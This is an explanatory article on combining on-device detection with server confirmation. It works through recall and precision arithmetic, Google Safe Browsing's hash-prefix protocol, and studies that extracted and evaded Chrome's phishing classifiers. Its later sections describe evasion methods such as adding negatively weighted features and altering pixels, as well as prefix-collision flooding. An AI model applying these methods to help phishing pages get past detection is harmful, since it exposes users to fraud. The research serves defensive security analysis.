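# On-device detection confirmed by a private server check

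## How a local flag and a server check combine

Some security and content-safety systems combine on-device detection with a private server check. A small model, hash function or list on the user's phone or computer flags items that may be harmful, such as a web page that imitates a bank's login form or a photo that matches a known image of child abuse. The device then queries the operator's server about those items, and a second model or list, which nobody outside the operator can inspect, determines what happens. Google's Chrome browser has used this method against phishing pages, and Apple proposed a version of it in 2021 for photos being uploaded to its cloud storage.

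The local check runs on the device, and the server check runs on the operator's machines. A flag is a positive result from the local check. The verdict is the system's final decision after the server responds. Either check can produce false positives (harmless content it treats as harmful) and false negatives (harmful content it misses). A check's recall is the share of harmful items it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it treats as harmful.

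Anyone who owns the device can, with enough patience, extract the local check from it. This gives them what security researchers call white-box access, meaning they have the model's weights and code and can test it offline without limit. Nobody outside the operator has that access to the server check, so an outsider can at most send it inputs and see what it returns.

### Why operators split the work

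The device already has the content, so it can check it immediately and without a network connection, and anything it does not flag never has to leave the device. But the device has limited memory and battery, its copy of the model or list becomes outdated between updates, and that copy can be extracted. The server can run a much larger model on data that is minutes old, and the operator can keep that model or list secret from people who want to test their work against it. However, if the server checked everything, the operator would receive a running record of what its users read and photograph, and would have to pay for all the checks.

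Doctors split tests in the same way, mostly to save money. They give everyone a cheap test and keep the expensive one for those who test positive. In *Evaluation of nine HIV rapid test kits*, which helped Nigeria choose its national testing procedure, one combination of kits was just as accurate when used in series as when everyone got both main tests at once, and it cost US$0.99 instead of US$2.20.

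### Two kinds of hash

Many local checks use a list, usually of hashes. A hash function turns an input of any size into a short code.

A cryptographic hash changes completely when even one bit of the input changes. Nobody should be able to work out the input from the hash, or find two different inputs with the same hash (a collision). This makes it suitable for identifying an exact web address or file. Unless the list contains a wrong entry, a match is almost never a false positive. However, the check misses altered copies, because saving a picture again at slightly lower quality gives it a new hash that isn't on the list.

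A perceptual hash is a short code that stays the same, or nearly so, when someone resizes, crops or recompresses an image. It tolerates changes that would defeat a cryptographic hash by ignoring small differences, so similar images collide, or share a hash, by design. The security question is whether someone can make two images that look nothing alike collide. Cryptographers expect their hash functions to resist such attacks even after publication, but perceptual hashes come with no comparable assurance once an attacker has the code.

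### The arithmetic of confirmation

Suppose people open 1,000,000 web pages and 100 of them are malicious. The local check has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags 80 of the malicious pages and 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. Precision, the share of flagged pages that are malicious, is 0.8%. A browser that acted on these flags alone would interrupt people wrongly about 125 times for each time it protected someone.

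If the device sends only the flagged pages to a server check with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, the server confirms 76 of the 80 malicious pages and wrongly confirms about 10 of the 9,999 good ones. Precision rises from 0.8% to 88%, and recall drops from 80% to 76%.

In general, if both checks must agree, the combined recall $R$ and the combined false-positive rate $F$ are

$$R = r_L \, r_S, \qquad F = f_L \, f_S,$$

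where $r_L$ and $f_L$ belong to the local check and $r_S$ and $f_S$ to the server check. The formulas hold when the two checks err independently: once you know whether a page is malicious, the local result tells you nothing more about how the server will answer. Gass (2020), in *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, gives the same formulas for tests for tropical diseases. *Cascade Detector Analysis and Application to Biomedical Microscopy* (2025) proves the one for recall in a system that scans a slide coarsely and then looks again, at high resolution, only where the coarse scan found something.

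Another way to calculate this is with odds. The likelihood ratio of a check is its recall divided by its false-positive rate. A positive result multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by this ratio. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, points out that the ratios multiply if the checks are independent. In the example, they are 80 for the local check and 950 for the server check, so 76,000 together. A random page starts at odds of 1 to 9,999, and a page that both checks flag as malicious has odds of 7.6 to 1, which is the same 88% probability as before.

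Confirmation matters because harmful items are rare. Gass shows that when 1% of people carry an infection, a test that clears 99% of healthy people still gives about as many false positives as true ones, even if it never misses a case. In the example, only 1 item in 10,000 is harmful, so false positives would make up a much larger share of the same test's results. Axelsson (1999) found the same problem in intrusion detection systems, which watch computers for break-ins. On what he considered reasonable assumptions, an alarm is credible only if the false-alarm rate is around 1 in 100,000, and he suspected that this might be unattainable. The two checks in the example have a combined false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, although neither comes near it alone.

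The server cannot recover malicious pages that the local check missed, however. Even if the server had 100% recall, the system would catch only 80 malicious pages, because the other 20 never reach the server. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect in clinics. A patient with a false negative on the first test never gets the second, however good the second is. Requiring two positives cannot raise sensitivity (the medical word for recall) above that of a single test.

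The textbook advice is to make the first stage miss almost nothing, even if it produces many false positives. The classic example in computer vision is Viola and Jones's face detector, described in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*. A typical image contains about 50,000 windows to check and at most a few dozen faces. They built a very fast pre-filter that almost never misses a face but wrongly passes half of all other windows, and they put similar filters at the front of a chain of 38 stages. The average window goes through fewer than two stages. The chain finds over 90% of faces, with about one false positive per million windows. If the stages were independent, each would have to keep about 99.7% of faces for the chain to keep 90%.

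An operator of an on-device check can't just copy the face detector's design. If the local check in the example were tuned to 99% recall at a 50% false-positive rate, the device would send the server about half of everything its user opens. A false positive in a face detector only wastes computing time, but in a browser it also reveals to the operator which page someone was reading. I expect this to push operators toward local checks that flag little, which lowers recall, and the server can't recover what the local check misses.

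### When the two checks err together

These figures assume that the two checks are independent, which is seldom true in practice. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives limits that hold whatever the dependence between two tests. If both must be positive, the combined recall lies between $r_L + r_S - 1$ and the smaller of the two recalls, and the combined false-positive rate can be as high as the smaller of the two false-positive rates. In the example, recall stays between 75% and 80%, so dependence hardly changes it. The number of good pages wrongly flagged can be anything from 0 to 1,000, and at 1,000 the precision is about 7%.

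Even moderate dependence between the two stages lowers precision sharply. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* models dependence by adding a covariance term to the product of the two rates, and treats the midpoint of that term's possible range as moderate dependence. At the midpoint, the system in the example catches 78 malicious pages, two more than under independence, but it also blocks 505 good ones, so its precision is 13%. *Agentic Security* instead models dependence as the share of the first stage's mistakes on which the second stage simply copies the first. At 100%, the second stage adds nothing. Even at 1%, the wrong verdicts in the example rise from 10 to 110, and precision falls to 41%.

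Fanshawe and colleagues measured what happens when the second check repeats the first. In Oxford, 1,309 patients with symptoms took the same stool test for hidden blood twice. The first test wrongly flagged 129 of the 1,299 who did not have bowel cancer. If the second test's errors had been independent of the first's, it would have wrongly flagged about 11 of those 129 again, but it flagged 63. Only ten patients had cancer, which is too few to draw conclusions about recall, but the second test also missed the one case the first had missed.

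Checking with a second, different model adds more information than running the same model twice, but sometimes not much more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of language models and found that when two of them were both wrong, they agreed 42% of the time on one collection of benchmark results and 60% on another, about double the baseline or more. These figures don't carry over directly to checks that answer only "harmful" or "harmless", because two such checks always agree when both are wrong. But the pattern behind the figures probably does carry over. Models agreed more in their errors when they came from the same developer, had the same base architecture or were of similar size. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, so improving both checks may not solve the problem. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine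 Learning Models*, likewise found a substantial risk of joint errors, particularly where models share algorithms, training data or an underlying foundation model. Training the small local model on the outputs of the large server model is convenient, but it builds in this dependence.

The remedy is for the server to use different evidence from the local model. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* accepts the independence assumption only for tests that rely on different biology, such as visible tissue damage and a test for genetic material. A rough equivalent would be a local model that judges a page by its appearance and a server check that uses the age and history of the web address. *Agentic Security* similarly recommends using another model provider, another kind of evidence, or a rule-based check on some property that the first-stage model cannot fake.

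### When an attacker chooses the errors

A recall of 80% is an average over the malicious pages the operator tested. It is a poor guide to how the local check performs on a page whose author runs the check on his own computer and keeps changing the page until it is no longer flagged. The local check misses that page, so the device never sends it to the server, and the quality of the server check makes no difference.

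Suppose half of the 100 malicious pages come from people who do this. The local check flags 40 of the other 50 and the server confirms 38, so the system's recall is 38%, compared with the 76% the operator expected from its own tests. A perfect server would raise recall to 40%.

The operator may not notice what the local check misses, because a server that receives only flags has no record of the pages the check did not flag. Its logs show only how often a flag was wrong. Medical statisticians call this problem partial verification. If only people who test positive go on to the definitive examination, the study has no data on the cases the tests missed. Fanshawe and colleagues note that unadjusted estimates of accuracy are then biased. To find the misses, the operator needs user reports, outside lists, or a sample of unflagged items, and sampling gives up some of the privacy that the local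 check was meant to protect.

### Three arrangements

The server lowers false negatives only if it also receives items that the local check did not flag. Systems differ in whether they allow this, and there are three basic arrangements.

Under flags-only confirmation, the device sends what the local check flags and nothing else. This is the arrangement of the worked example.

A device with a safe list stores items known to be good and asks the server about everything else. The formulas still apply if "not on the list" counts as the flag. Suppose the list covers 90% of the good pages and also includes one of the 100 malicious pages, either by mistake or because someone broke into a listed site. The local recall is then 99% and the local false-positive rate is 10%.

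When the server checks everything, any local detector can speed up an answer or provide one when the connection is lost, but it no longer determines what the server receives.

The table applies the same server check, with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, to the same million pages, assuming independent errors.

| Arrangement | Pages sent to the server | Malicious pages caught (of 100) | Good pages blocked | Precision |
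|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local check alone | 0 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Flags only | 10,079 | 76 | 10 | 88% |
| Safe list | 100,089 | 94 | 100 | 48% |
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |

In the bottom row, where the server checks everything, even a good server check is wrong in ten of every eleven blocks, because no local check has filtered out good pages first. In practice an operator would set a stricter threshold on the server and accept lower recall, so the figures for the safe list and for checking everything are a starting point. The more the device sends, the lower the server's own false-positive rate has to be, and the more the operator learns about its users unless cryptography hides the lookups.

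Dependence also limits how much the wider arrangements gain. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among people whom the first cleared. Of the 20 malicious pages that the local check misses, an independent server would catch 19, but a server that tends to miss the same pages would catch fewer, possibly far fewer.

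### What an attacker with the local check can aim for

How much the local check helps an attacker evade detection depends on the arrangement. If the server checks only pages that the device flags, the local check is all the attacker needs, because they can adjust a page offline until it raises no flag before publishing it. A safe list gives the attacker nothing to test a page against, so they have to get onto the list, for instance by taking over a site already on it, or fool the server. If the server checks everything, having the local model helps only to the extent that an input that fools one model tends to fool another.

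An attacker can also force false flags by making harmless content that the local check classifies as harmful. The target might be a competitor's website or a person who receives a doctored picture. Under flags-only confirmation, a false flag alone does limited damage because the device only sends the item to the server, though that already discloses something private. The verdict is wrong only if the server makes the same mistake. The 0.1% in the example doesn't show how often that happens with forged pages, because the operator measured it on ordinary ones.

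A third aim of forging flags in bulk is to overload the server or the people behind it. If staff spent one minute on every flag in the example, they would take 168 hours to find 80 malicious pages, and 10,000 forged flags would roughly double the time. A server check placed before the reviewers leaves them only 86 pages, and an attacker must then get forgeries past the server to add to their work. Overload can also help attackers evade detection, because an operator with too many flags may raise the threshold of the local check, which lets more harmful pages through for everyone.

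The attacker's last aim is to learn what is on the server's list, where its threshold lies and which changes alter its answer. The local check helps because it shows in advance which inputs will reach the server, and it may also reveal something about the server check if the operator derived it from the server's model or list. But the attacker still has to send live queries to get any sign of the verdict. The operator can count, slow down or refuse those queries, which it cannot do with tests that an attacker runs offline on an extracted copy of the local check.

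## Google Safe Browsing: from local hash lists to real-time server checks

Google Safe Browsing warns people before they open a web page that Google knows to be used for phishing, malware or unwanted software. Chrome, Firefox and Safari all use it, and Google (2024) says the service protects more than 5 billion devices. Its local check uses a list of hashed web addresses rather than a model, which makes it the simplest case of a local flag that a server confirms. For years the browser contacted Google only when an address matched the local list. In March 2024, Chrome switched its standard level of protection to checking every page with Google unless the page is on a list of known-safe sites.

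### Looking up an address without sending it

In an early version of the service, the browser sent Google each address in plain text, which could give Google a record of everything a user visited. Later versions sent part of the address's hash instead. *Evolving the Safe Browsing API* (Schechter and Wozniak, 2016) announced the fourth version of the protocol, and Google (2022) describes how Chrome used it.

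Chrome first "canonicalises" the address, or puts it into a standard form, for instance by dropping anything after a # sign. It then derives shorter addresses from it. For evil.example.com/blah, the full set is evil.example.com/blah, evil.example.com/, example.com/blah and example.com/. An attacker can create any number of subdomains and paths on a domain he owns, and the shorter addresses let a single list entry cover all of them.

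Next, Chrome computes the 32-byte SHA-256 hash of each form and looks for its first 4 bytes in lists stored on the device. The lists hold only these 4-byte prefixes, and Chrome updates them roughly every 30 minutes. If nothing matches, as is the case for more than 99% of addresses, Chrome loads the page without contacting Google. If a prefix matches, Chrome sends that prefix to Google. The server returns the full hashes of all listed addresses that begin with it, and Chrome shows a warning only if one of them matches a hash it computed.

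Google gives a toy example with 2-byte prefixes. Three of the four forms of evil.example.com/blah match the local list, so Chrome sends three prefixes and gets three full hashes back. One is identical to a hash that Chrome computed, so Chrome shows a warning. The other two are hashes of unrelated addresses and share only their first 2 bytes with the hashes Chrome computed.

With 4-byte prefixes such accidents are rarer, but they still happen. There are $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible prefixes. If the local list holds 4 million of them, the chance that a random hash matches one is

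$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000}{2^{32}} \approx 0.093\%,$$

or about 1 in 1,074. Educated Guesswork, a blog, gives a rate of about 1 in 1,400, which implies a list of about 3 million prefixes. A page with four forms has four chances to match, so the first figure gives a false flag on about one harmless page in 270. A browser that warned on the prefix alone would block those pages for everyone, every time, because a page's hash never changes. The server check removes practically all of these errors, because it uses the full hashes.

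The device could avoid the problem by storing full hashes, but they take up far more space. *A Privacy Analysis of Google and Yandex Safe Browsing* (Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux, 2015) reports the size of both options when Google's malware and phishing lists together had about 630,000 entries. The prefixes took up 1.3 MB and the full hashes 19.1 MB.

### What the server could not catch

If an address is on Google's full list, its prefix is on any up-to-date copy of the local list, so checking prefixes does not in itself cause false negatives. The browser misses an unsafe site if Google has not found it yet, or if Google has found it but its prefix has not reached the device. In the second case the server could identify the site, but the browser doesn't query the server because it finds no matching prefix.

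An attacker can exploit this without changing his page. He can hash his address, compare it with the list on his own computer and move to a new domain once the old one appears there. New subdomains and paths don't help him once Google has listed the whole domain, so evasion costs him roughly the price of a domain name.

By 2024 the delay had become serious. Google reported that local lists were updated every 30 to 60 minutes and that most unsafe sites existed for less than 10 minutes. Suppose a site lasts 10 minutes, Google lists it the moment it appears, and victims arrive at a steady rate. If devices update every 30 minutes, on average only 1 in 6 victims' devices will have fetched the new entry before the visit. With updates every 60 minutes, it's 1 in 12. These are upper limits, because Google can't list a site the moment it goes online.

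Google has published slightly different figures for how long malicious sites last. Google's developer guide *Migration From V4* states that, as of 2021, 60% of sites that deliver attacks lived less than 10 minutes. Li and Bawa (2024), in *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, write that the "average" malicious site does. The first figure is more useful because a few long-lived sites could pull an average well above 10 minutes even if most sites still disappeared quickly.

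Li and Bawa, who manage the product at Google, expected real-time checks to block 25% more phishing attempts. The developer guide attributes about 25–30% of missed phishing protection to stale lists. The first percentage is a share of the attempts that Chrome already blocked, and the second is a share of those it missed. If both describe the same attempts, and if real-time checks remove the whole delay, then the older scheme would have blocked about 50–55% of phishing attempts and the new one should block about 63–68%. This is only a rough reconstruction because Google doesn't describe how it measured either figure. It suggests that most of the remaining misses are sites that Google has not identified, which a faster list can't block.

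### From a list of bad sites to a list of safe ones

Google's *Real Time Mode*, part of the specification for version 5 of the protocol, sets out the new procedure. With the relay that Chrome uses, it runs as follows:

1. The browser computes the full hashes of the address and its shorter forms, and looks for them in a stored list of sites that are probably harmless, which Google calls the Global Cache. If any form is there, the browser skips the live check and runs the older check against its local list of bad prefixes.
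2. Otherwise, the browser looks in a temporary cache of recent server answers.
3. The browser cuts the remaining hashes to 4 bytes, encrypts these prefixes with a public key from Google and sends them to a relay.
4. The relay removes the user's IP address and passes the encrypted prefixes to Google.
5. Google decrypts them and returns the full hashes of all listed addresses that begin with any of them. The browser compares these with its own hashes and warns the user if one matches.

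Steps 3 and 4 use a relay scheme called Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP). Fastly, a company that runs servers for many websites, operates the relay for Chrome. Fastly knows who sent each request but can't read it, while Google can read the prefixes but doesn't learn who sent them. This protection holds as long as the two companies don't combine their records.

The safe list limits the number of live checks, but a false match on it would cancel a live check, while a false match on a threat list causes only one extra request to the server. If the safe list contained 4 million 4-byte prefixes, an attacker could find an address that matched one of them in about 1,074 tries. According to Google's *Local Database*, the safe list uses full 32-byte hashes, while the threat lists still use 4-byte prefixes. Full hashes prevent this attack, which is probably reason enough to use the extra memory.

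Taking over a site on the safe list still helps an attacker, because Chrome runs only the local check there and can miss a new threat until the device downloads an updated threat list. Chrome skips the live check if any form of a URL matches the safe list, so an entry for a whole domain exempts every page on it. Google therefore has to be careful about listing domains where anyone can publish a page.

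The live check also has gaps that do not depend on the safe list. Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private* explains that Chrome uses the local list in some cases in Incognito mode, and when a request to the relay fails. Chrome also falls back to the local list on company networks that block the relay. Chromium's *How Safe Browsing Lookup Interacts with Navigation*, written before the 2024 change, describes a 5-second limit on slow checks, after which the page loads without a result. In 2024 Google was also introducing a way to load pages while the check is still running, which saves time but may let a user see a dangerous page before the warning.

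Even when the check works, it finds only sites that Google has already confirmed as unsafe. Google says it can miss very new sites and sites that show harmless content to Google's scanners but the real page to victims. Chrome's enhanced protection, which users have to switch on, looks for such sites by sending Google full addresses and samples of page content. Chrome also examines the page itself with an on-device classifier, which the next section describes.

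Not every browser has followed Chrome. Version 5 of the protocol offers three modes: the real-time mode, a mode that keeps no list on the device and asks Google about every address, and a "local list" mode that works like the older scheme. Firefox 147 moved to version 5 in January 2026, but Mozilla's *147.0 Firefox Release* (2026) specifies the local list mode. Google's *How To Guides* warn that this mode leaves a window of vulnerability to new threats, so Firefox still has the old delay. 9to5Mac reports that Apple has routed Safari's lookups through its own servers since iOS 14.5, which hides the user's IP address from Google.

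### Forcing browsers to ask

Each false flag triggers a request, and an attacker may want to cause many of them. With 4-byte prefixes, finding a harmless address that matches any of 4 million listed prefixes takes about 1,074 tries, which is almost no computation. But only visitors to the attacker's own page would then send a request, so the attacker also has to attract visitors. Matching one chosen prefix, such as that of a popular site's home page, takes about 4.3 billion tries.

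Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux (2014), in *(Un)Safe Browsing*, showed how an attacker could use prefix matches on harmless pages to make ordinary users flood Google's servers. The attacker finds an address whose hash shares a prefix with that of a popular page and puts malicious content there. Google detects it and adds the prefix to the list that every browser downloads. Browsers that open the popular page then find a match and ask Google for the full hashes. The users see no warning, but their requests add to the load on Google's servers. Ordinary flood defences look for machines that misbehave, but these browsers are following the protocol.

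They tested the search on a four-core laptop, where a Python program generated about 1.1 billion addresses on unregistered domains. By their count, these addresses covered 987 million different prefixes, or 23% of all possible ones, so this one collection had a 23% chance of containing a match for any popular page an attacker chose. Finding matches is therefore easy, and most of an attacker's money and effort would go into registering domains and getting Google to list the pages. The experiments did not cover those steps, so they don't establish that the flood would work against Google's servers.

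The attack can also make each answer larger. If several malicious addresses share a prefix, the server has to return all their hashes each time. The laptop found seven addresses for each of 45 prefixes. Seven full hashes come to 224 bytes, which is small for web traffic, so the number of requests matters more than the size of the answers.

An attacker could instead skip the popular pages and try to raise the rate of accidental matches everywhere, but this looks like a lot of effort for little effect. Google would have to find and list a million additional malicious pages for the rate in the example to rise from 0.093% to 0.116%. Gerbet and colleagues found a more effective attack on the Bloom filter in which Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, had once stored the list. A Bloom filter is a compact table that sometimes matches an entry it does not contain, and carefully chosen entries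 make these false matches more frequent. The false-positive rate doubled when 60% of the entries were well chosen. Chromium had dropped the filter in September 2012, two years before they published the result.

Caching limits the damage from a flood of requests. A browser stores the full hashes it receives and uses them for later checks of the same prefix until they expire. If 10 million devices visit the popular site and the answers expire after an hour, Google receives at most 10 million requests an hour for that prefix, however many pages the users open. Google sets the expiry time and can lengthen it under load, but browsers then receive updates for that prefix more slowly.

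The move to real-time checks weakens the attack but doesn't end it. Browsers now send a request for most pages that aren't on the safe list, so a forged match usually adds none there. The attack still works on pages on the safe list, which probably include the popular sites, because browsers check those pages against the local list of bad prefixes. But Google's servers now have to handle live checks of all the other pages, so the extra requests are probably a smaller share of its traffic than they would have been in 2014.

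An attacker who could keep Google's servers down, for example by overloading them, would switch off the protection for everyone, even on pages whose prefixes are on the local list. In *Local List Mode*, a browser that gets an error from the server treats the page as safe. In real-time mode, an error sends the browser back to the local list, and if the server fails there too, the page loads without a warning. No result in this literature suggests that anyone has come close to keeping the servers down.

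Gerbet and colleagues also looked for a fix. Mixing a secret key into the hashes would normally keep attackers from knowing which addresses collide, but the browser needs the key to compute the hashes, so an attacker can extract it from his own copy. Giving each user a different key would work, but Google would have to compute a separate list for every user. The remaining option was longer prefixes. Finding a match for a chosen 8-byte prefix takes about 18 billion billion tries, but the list grew from 1.3 MB to 3.9 MB in their measurements.

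### What a prefix reveals

Longer prefixes give the user less privacy. Google receives the prefix, and the more addresses share it, the harder it is to tell which one the user opened. Google reported in 2013 that it knew of 60 trillion addresses, and Gerbet and colleagues estimated that at most 14,757 of them would share any one 4-byte prefix. With 8-byte prefixes, the maximum falls to two, so sending the prefix amounts to sending the address itself.

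Version 5 of the protocol offers a way around this conflict. A browser may store hashes of other lengths but must send Google exactly 4 bytes. It could therefore store 8-byte prefixes, which are hard to forge, and still reveal only 4 bytes when one matches. Browsers don't yet get this benefit because the threat lists that Google publishes for version 5 still use 4-byte prefixes.

The figure of 14,757 also overstates the protection. Trail of Bits' *How safe browsing fails to protect user privacy* (2019) cites it as the number of addresses behind each prefix, but it is the maximum, and the average is slightly lower, at about 14,000. More importantly, people visit some addresses more often than others. If one of the 14,000 is a newspaper's front page and the rest are obscure archive pages, the front page is a sensible guess. Whole domains are even easier to guess, since at most three of the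 271 million registered in 2013 would share a prefix. Google could not be certain that a prefix stood for a domain rather than a page deep inside another site, but it could make a good guess.

The main result of the 2015 paper is that a request with two or more prefixes is often enough to identify the page. A browser sends several prefixes when several forms of an address are on the list, such as a page and its domain. An unrelated address has a 1 in $2^{64}$ chance of sharing two given prefixes, so realistically only other pages on the same site could match. Gerbet and colleagues examined a million popular domains and a million random ones in a public web archive. Two prefixes were enough to identify any page on about 60% of the popular domains and 56% of the random ones.

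This matters most if the operator, or a government that can compel it, wants to watch for particular visitors. The operator decides what goes on the list, so it could add the prefixes of a page that is not malicious. For example, if the list contained the prefixes of an academic conference's call for papers and of its domain, the operator would learn who had opened the call. It could also infer from requests over time that someone who opened the call and soon afterwards the submission page was probably about to submit a paper. At the time, each request carried a cookie, so the server could link requests from the same browser. Google said it used the cookie only to monitor the service and catch bugs.

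Gerbet and colleagues found little to suggest that Google used its lists this way. Among popular sites, they found 26 addresses, on two domains, that matched two prefixes in Google's malware list, and one more in the phishing list. Only 159 of Google's roughly 630,000 prefixes had no full hash behind them. Such entries could be used to record visits without ever causing a warning. The Russian search company Yandex ran a copy of the same design, and its lists looked more suspicious. In its phishing list, 99% of the prefixes had no full hash, and 1,352 popular addresses matched two prefixes, some of them on pornographic sites. Gerbet and colleagues offered tampering, errors and deliberate noise as possible explanations, but their data can't distinguish between them.

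Google said at the time, in a privacy notice that the paper quotes, that it "cannot determine the real URL from this information". The authors largely agreed for a single prefix, but they objected that the notice did not cover several prefixes at once. Google does not seem to have replied directly to that objection.

The relay that Google added in 2024 addresses the problem by preventing Google from learning who sent a request and from linking one request to the next. Real-time checks still reveal more about pages than the old scheme did, because the browser now sends prefixes for all the forms of an address that its cache can't settle, instead of only those that match the local list. A page with four forms often produces four prefixes, so by the reasoning of the 2015 paper, Google could frequently work out which page someone opened. Privacy therefore depends mostly on OHTTP and Fastly's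 independence, and only slightly on the prefixes being short.

Browsers that use the protocol without a relay do not get this protection. Google's *Overview* of version 5 describes OHTTP as optional, and says that Google uses IP addresses only for essential networking and to defend against floods of requests. The protocol lets these browsers make the prefixes less informative by sending each one in a separate request, or by adding random ones up to a total of 30. Firefox has long added decoys, as *How Safe Browsing works in Firefox* explains. Gerbet and colleagues thought that decoys help to hide a single prefix but not a pair, because random decoys are very unlikely to form a second plausible pair.

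They suggested that browsers send the domain's prefix first and more specific prefixes only if needed, so that Google would often learn only the domain. Hiding the query from the server altogether requires private information retrieval, which they considered too resource-intensive in 2015. Apple later built it into its URL filter.

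## Chrome's phishing classifier and what its extraction showed

Chrome runs a small classifier on the device to catch phishing sites that are not yet on Google's blocklist. It reports suspicious pages to Google, whose servers make the final decision. Researchers extracted versions of this classifier in 2016 and 2023 and evaded both. Another group found that the classifier also missed most phishing pages that had not been specially altered.

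### How Chrome scores a page

Chromium's *Safe Browsing*, a design document from about 2016, explains that Chrome downloads the model at startup and fetches updates periodically. The classifier runs in the process that displays the page, because that process can access the page's text.

The original model uses three kinds of features. Some come from the address, such as whether it contains an IP address instead of a domain name. Others come from the structure of the page, such as whether it has a password field, what share of its links lead to other sites, and whether it contains more than six scripts. The rest are words in the text.

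Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, reconstructed the formula in 2016. It is a logistic regression with 2,130 rules. The first rule is a constant, and each of the others combines one to four features:

$$L = W_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{2130} W_i \prod_{j=1}^{n_i} V_{i,j}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{e^{L}}{1+e^{L}}$$

Here $W_i$ is the weight of rule $i$, $n_i$ is the number of features in it, and $V_{i,j}$ is the value of its $j$-th feature, between 0 and 1. If a page lacks one of a rule's features, that value is 0 and the rule adds nothing. Chrome flagged a page if its score reached 0.5, which is the same as $L$ reaching 0.

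One rule, for example, depended on a single feature and had a weight of 2.52, so having that feature multiplied a page's odds of being phishing by about 12. Another combined two features and had a weight of −1.27, which divided the odds by about 3.6.

Since September 2020, Chrome has downloaded the threshold along with the model, so Google can change how much the classifier flags without releasing a new browser version. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google changed the threshold to 0.9, then to 0.2, then back to 0.5.

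By April 2023 Google had added a second model that judges how the page looks. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, by Miao, Feng and colleagues, describes how it works. Chrome takes a screenshot, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it to 224 by 224 and passes it to a neural network. The network returns 19 scores, one for harmless pages and 18 for different kinds of phishing, each with its own threshold. Google hashed the names of the 18 kinds, but Miao and colleagues inferred from the results on real pages that the kinds probably stand for brands that phishers often imitate, such as Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Netflix.

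If either model's score exceeds a threshold, Chrome sends Google a report with the full address and the page's features. In the versions that Pourmohamad and colleagues studied, the report had 21 other fields, including how often the user had visited the address and which redirects led there. A false positive therefore reveals far more to Google than Safe Browsing's 4-byte prefixes do. Nobody outside Google knows how its servers then decide, but Pourmohamad and colleagues suspect that the servers visit the page.

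### Whether the warning waits for the server

Published descriptions disagree about whether Chrome waits for Google's servers before warning the user. Liang and colleagues found that Chrome blocks a page only after the servers confirm that it is phishing. Pourmohamad and colleagues write that Chrome shows a warning as soon as the local score passes the threshold and reports the page at the same time, although elsewhere in the paper they write that the server makes the final decision. The design document doesn't resolve the disagreement.

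Chromium (2020) publishes the source file that runs the check, and Google still revises it. In a copy from June 2026, when the classifier flags a page, Chrome sends a report to Google and shows a warning only if the server classifies the page as phishing or a scam, or if Chrome has stored a result for the same address from an earlier check. The check starts after the browser has switched to the new page, so the user may already be reading or typing. If the user leaves the page before the reply arrives, Chrome shows no warning, but the report still goes to Google.

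The server makes the final decision in both Liang and colleagues' 2016 account and the 2026 code, so it probably did in the years between as well. On an ordinary page load, Chrome sends nothing if the score is below the thresholds. This is flags-only confirmation, so evading detection only requires getting past the local check.

### What the 2016 extraction recovered

Google stored the model's features as SHA-256 hashes so that anyone who extracted the model would find the weights but not what they applied to. But a hash hides an input only if the input is hard to guess, and many of these features were ordinary words or fixed labels. Liang and colleagues hashed large public collections of text and compared the results with the model. Within about a dozen hours, they had identified 815 of the 1,009 features. This gave them 1,807 complete rules, or 84.8% of the total, including most of those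 with large weights. They recovered another 196 rules in part and could not recover any of the remaining 127.

They then altered phishing pages in two ways, by adding features with negative weights and by removing features with positive ones. A page with $L = 1$, for example, has a score of 0.73. If its author adds the two features of the rule with weight −1.27, $L$ falls to −0.27 and the score to 0.43, so Chrome no longer reports the page. Miao and colleagues point out that such changes can leave the page looking exactly the same, because they affect only the code behind it.

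Liang and colleagues tried this on 100 recent pages from PhishTank, a public database of phishing sites, and got all 100 past the classifier in the latest version of Chrome. They tested only the local classifier, so the result doesn't show how long such pages would have stayed off Google's blocklist. Google could still have found them through its own crawling or a user's report.

Liang and colleagues reviewed the defences then available and concluded that protecting a classifier on the user's device was still an open problem. Seven years later, Miao and colleagues found that the 2016 method still worked on Chrome's model that scores text and page structure.

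### Fooling the image classifier

The image classifier is harder to evade unnoticed, because the attacker has to change how the page looks while keeping it a convincing imitation. Miao and colleagues, from the same university group as Liang, extracted the 3.05 MB model from a running browser. The compact format Chrome uses doesn't support computing which pixels most affect the scores, so they rebuilt the model in a fuller format that does. The rebuilt and original models reached the same decisions on 20 test pages.

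The researchers collected 135 real phishing pages that the image classifier flagged, and changed selected pixels in each. The classifier then flagged none of them. The researchers judged that ordinary users would have difficulty noticing the changes. The result is stronger than one from arbitrary phishing pages because the classifier had caught all 135 before the changes.

They also tried two lightweight defences, which made the classifier flag most of the altered pages again. Part of this gain may be temporary, because an attacker can extract a hardened model too and search for new changes. The defences could still make that search slower and the changes more visible.

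Evasion doesn't always work this well. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested easy, realistic changes on phishing detectors built for research. These changes lowered performance by 3–10%, and some detectors withstood the most realistic attacks. The complete failures in Chrome's case were probably due in large part to the attackers having the exact model.

### Most phishing pages never reached the server

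Pourmohamad and colleagues studied the classifier from 2019 to 2023. They read and compiled Chromium's source code, opened phishing sites from PhishTank and took the scores from the browser's debug logs. As a check, they opened 100 more sites in both Chrome and Chromium and got identical classifications.

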